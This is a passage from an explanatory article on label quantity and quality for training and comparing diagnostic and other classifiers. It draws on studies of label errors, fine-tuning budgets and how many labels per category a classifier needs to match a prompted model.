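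The proof covers questions with two answers and large budgets, though a search of nearly five billion combinations of settings suggests that the result also holds for small budgets. The result can fail if label errors favour the worse model, which is a serious risk in medicine if one of the models was trained on labels from the same readers who labelled the test set. A developer could therefore reasonably use single labels for most of the training and save repeated readings, discussion or further tests for the test set, much as Google reserved adjudicated grades for tuning its retinal model.

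Comparing models can take many labels even when the labels are perfect. Some models answer only when they are confident and leave the rest to a doctor, so a test has to check whether their confidence is justified. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) compared different ways of scoring confidence on 10,000 ordinary images. Identifying the best one with certainty took 68% to 91% of the labels.

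### Pretrained models and small labelled sets

Jang and colleagues trained their network from scratch. Developers now often start with a model pretrained on a large amount of other data, then fine-tune it on labels for the task. This requires fewer labels, but random errors are less likely to cancel out in a smaller set.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) measured the trade-off by fine-tuning language models on five sets of yes-or-no questions. Accurate labels cost $1 each and less accurate ones cost 10 cents. Buying only cheap labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best with $256 to just under $1,024, and buying only accurate labels worked best with larger budgets. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that large pretrained models often tend towards correct answers even when their labels are poor. That tendency may not help when the right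 label depends on a convention, such as where a panel draws the line between atypia and DCIS.

More recent evidence suggests that the number of labels needed varies greatly between tasks. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) compared prompting a model with training classifiers on labelled text. The best of these classifiers needed at most 20 labels per category to match the prompted model on bank customers' questions, about 95 on tweets and about 500 on complaints about financial products. With 80 to 100 labels per category, a small fine-tuned model scored from 5.5 points below the prompted model to 1.2 points above it.

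None of these tasks was medical, so the numbers may not carry over to diagnosis. But if a few hundred labels are enough for a diagnostic task, a developer could afford to have several specialists discuss every training case, which would be impossible with a million images.
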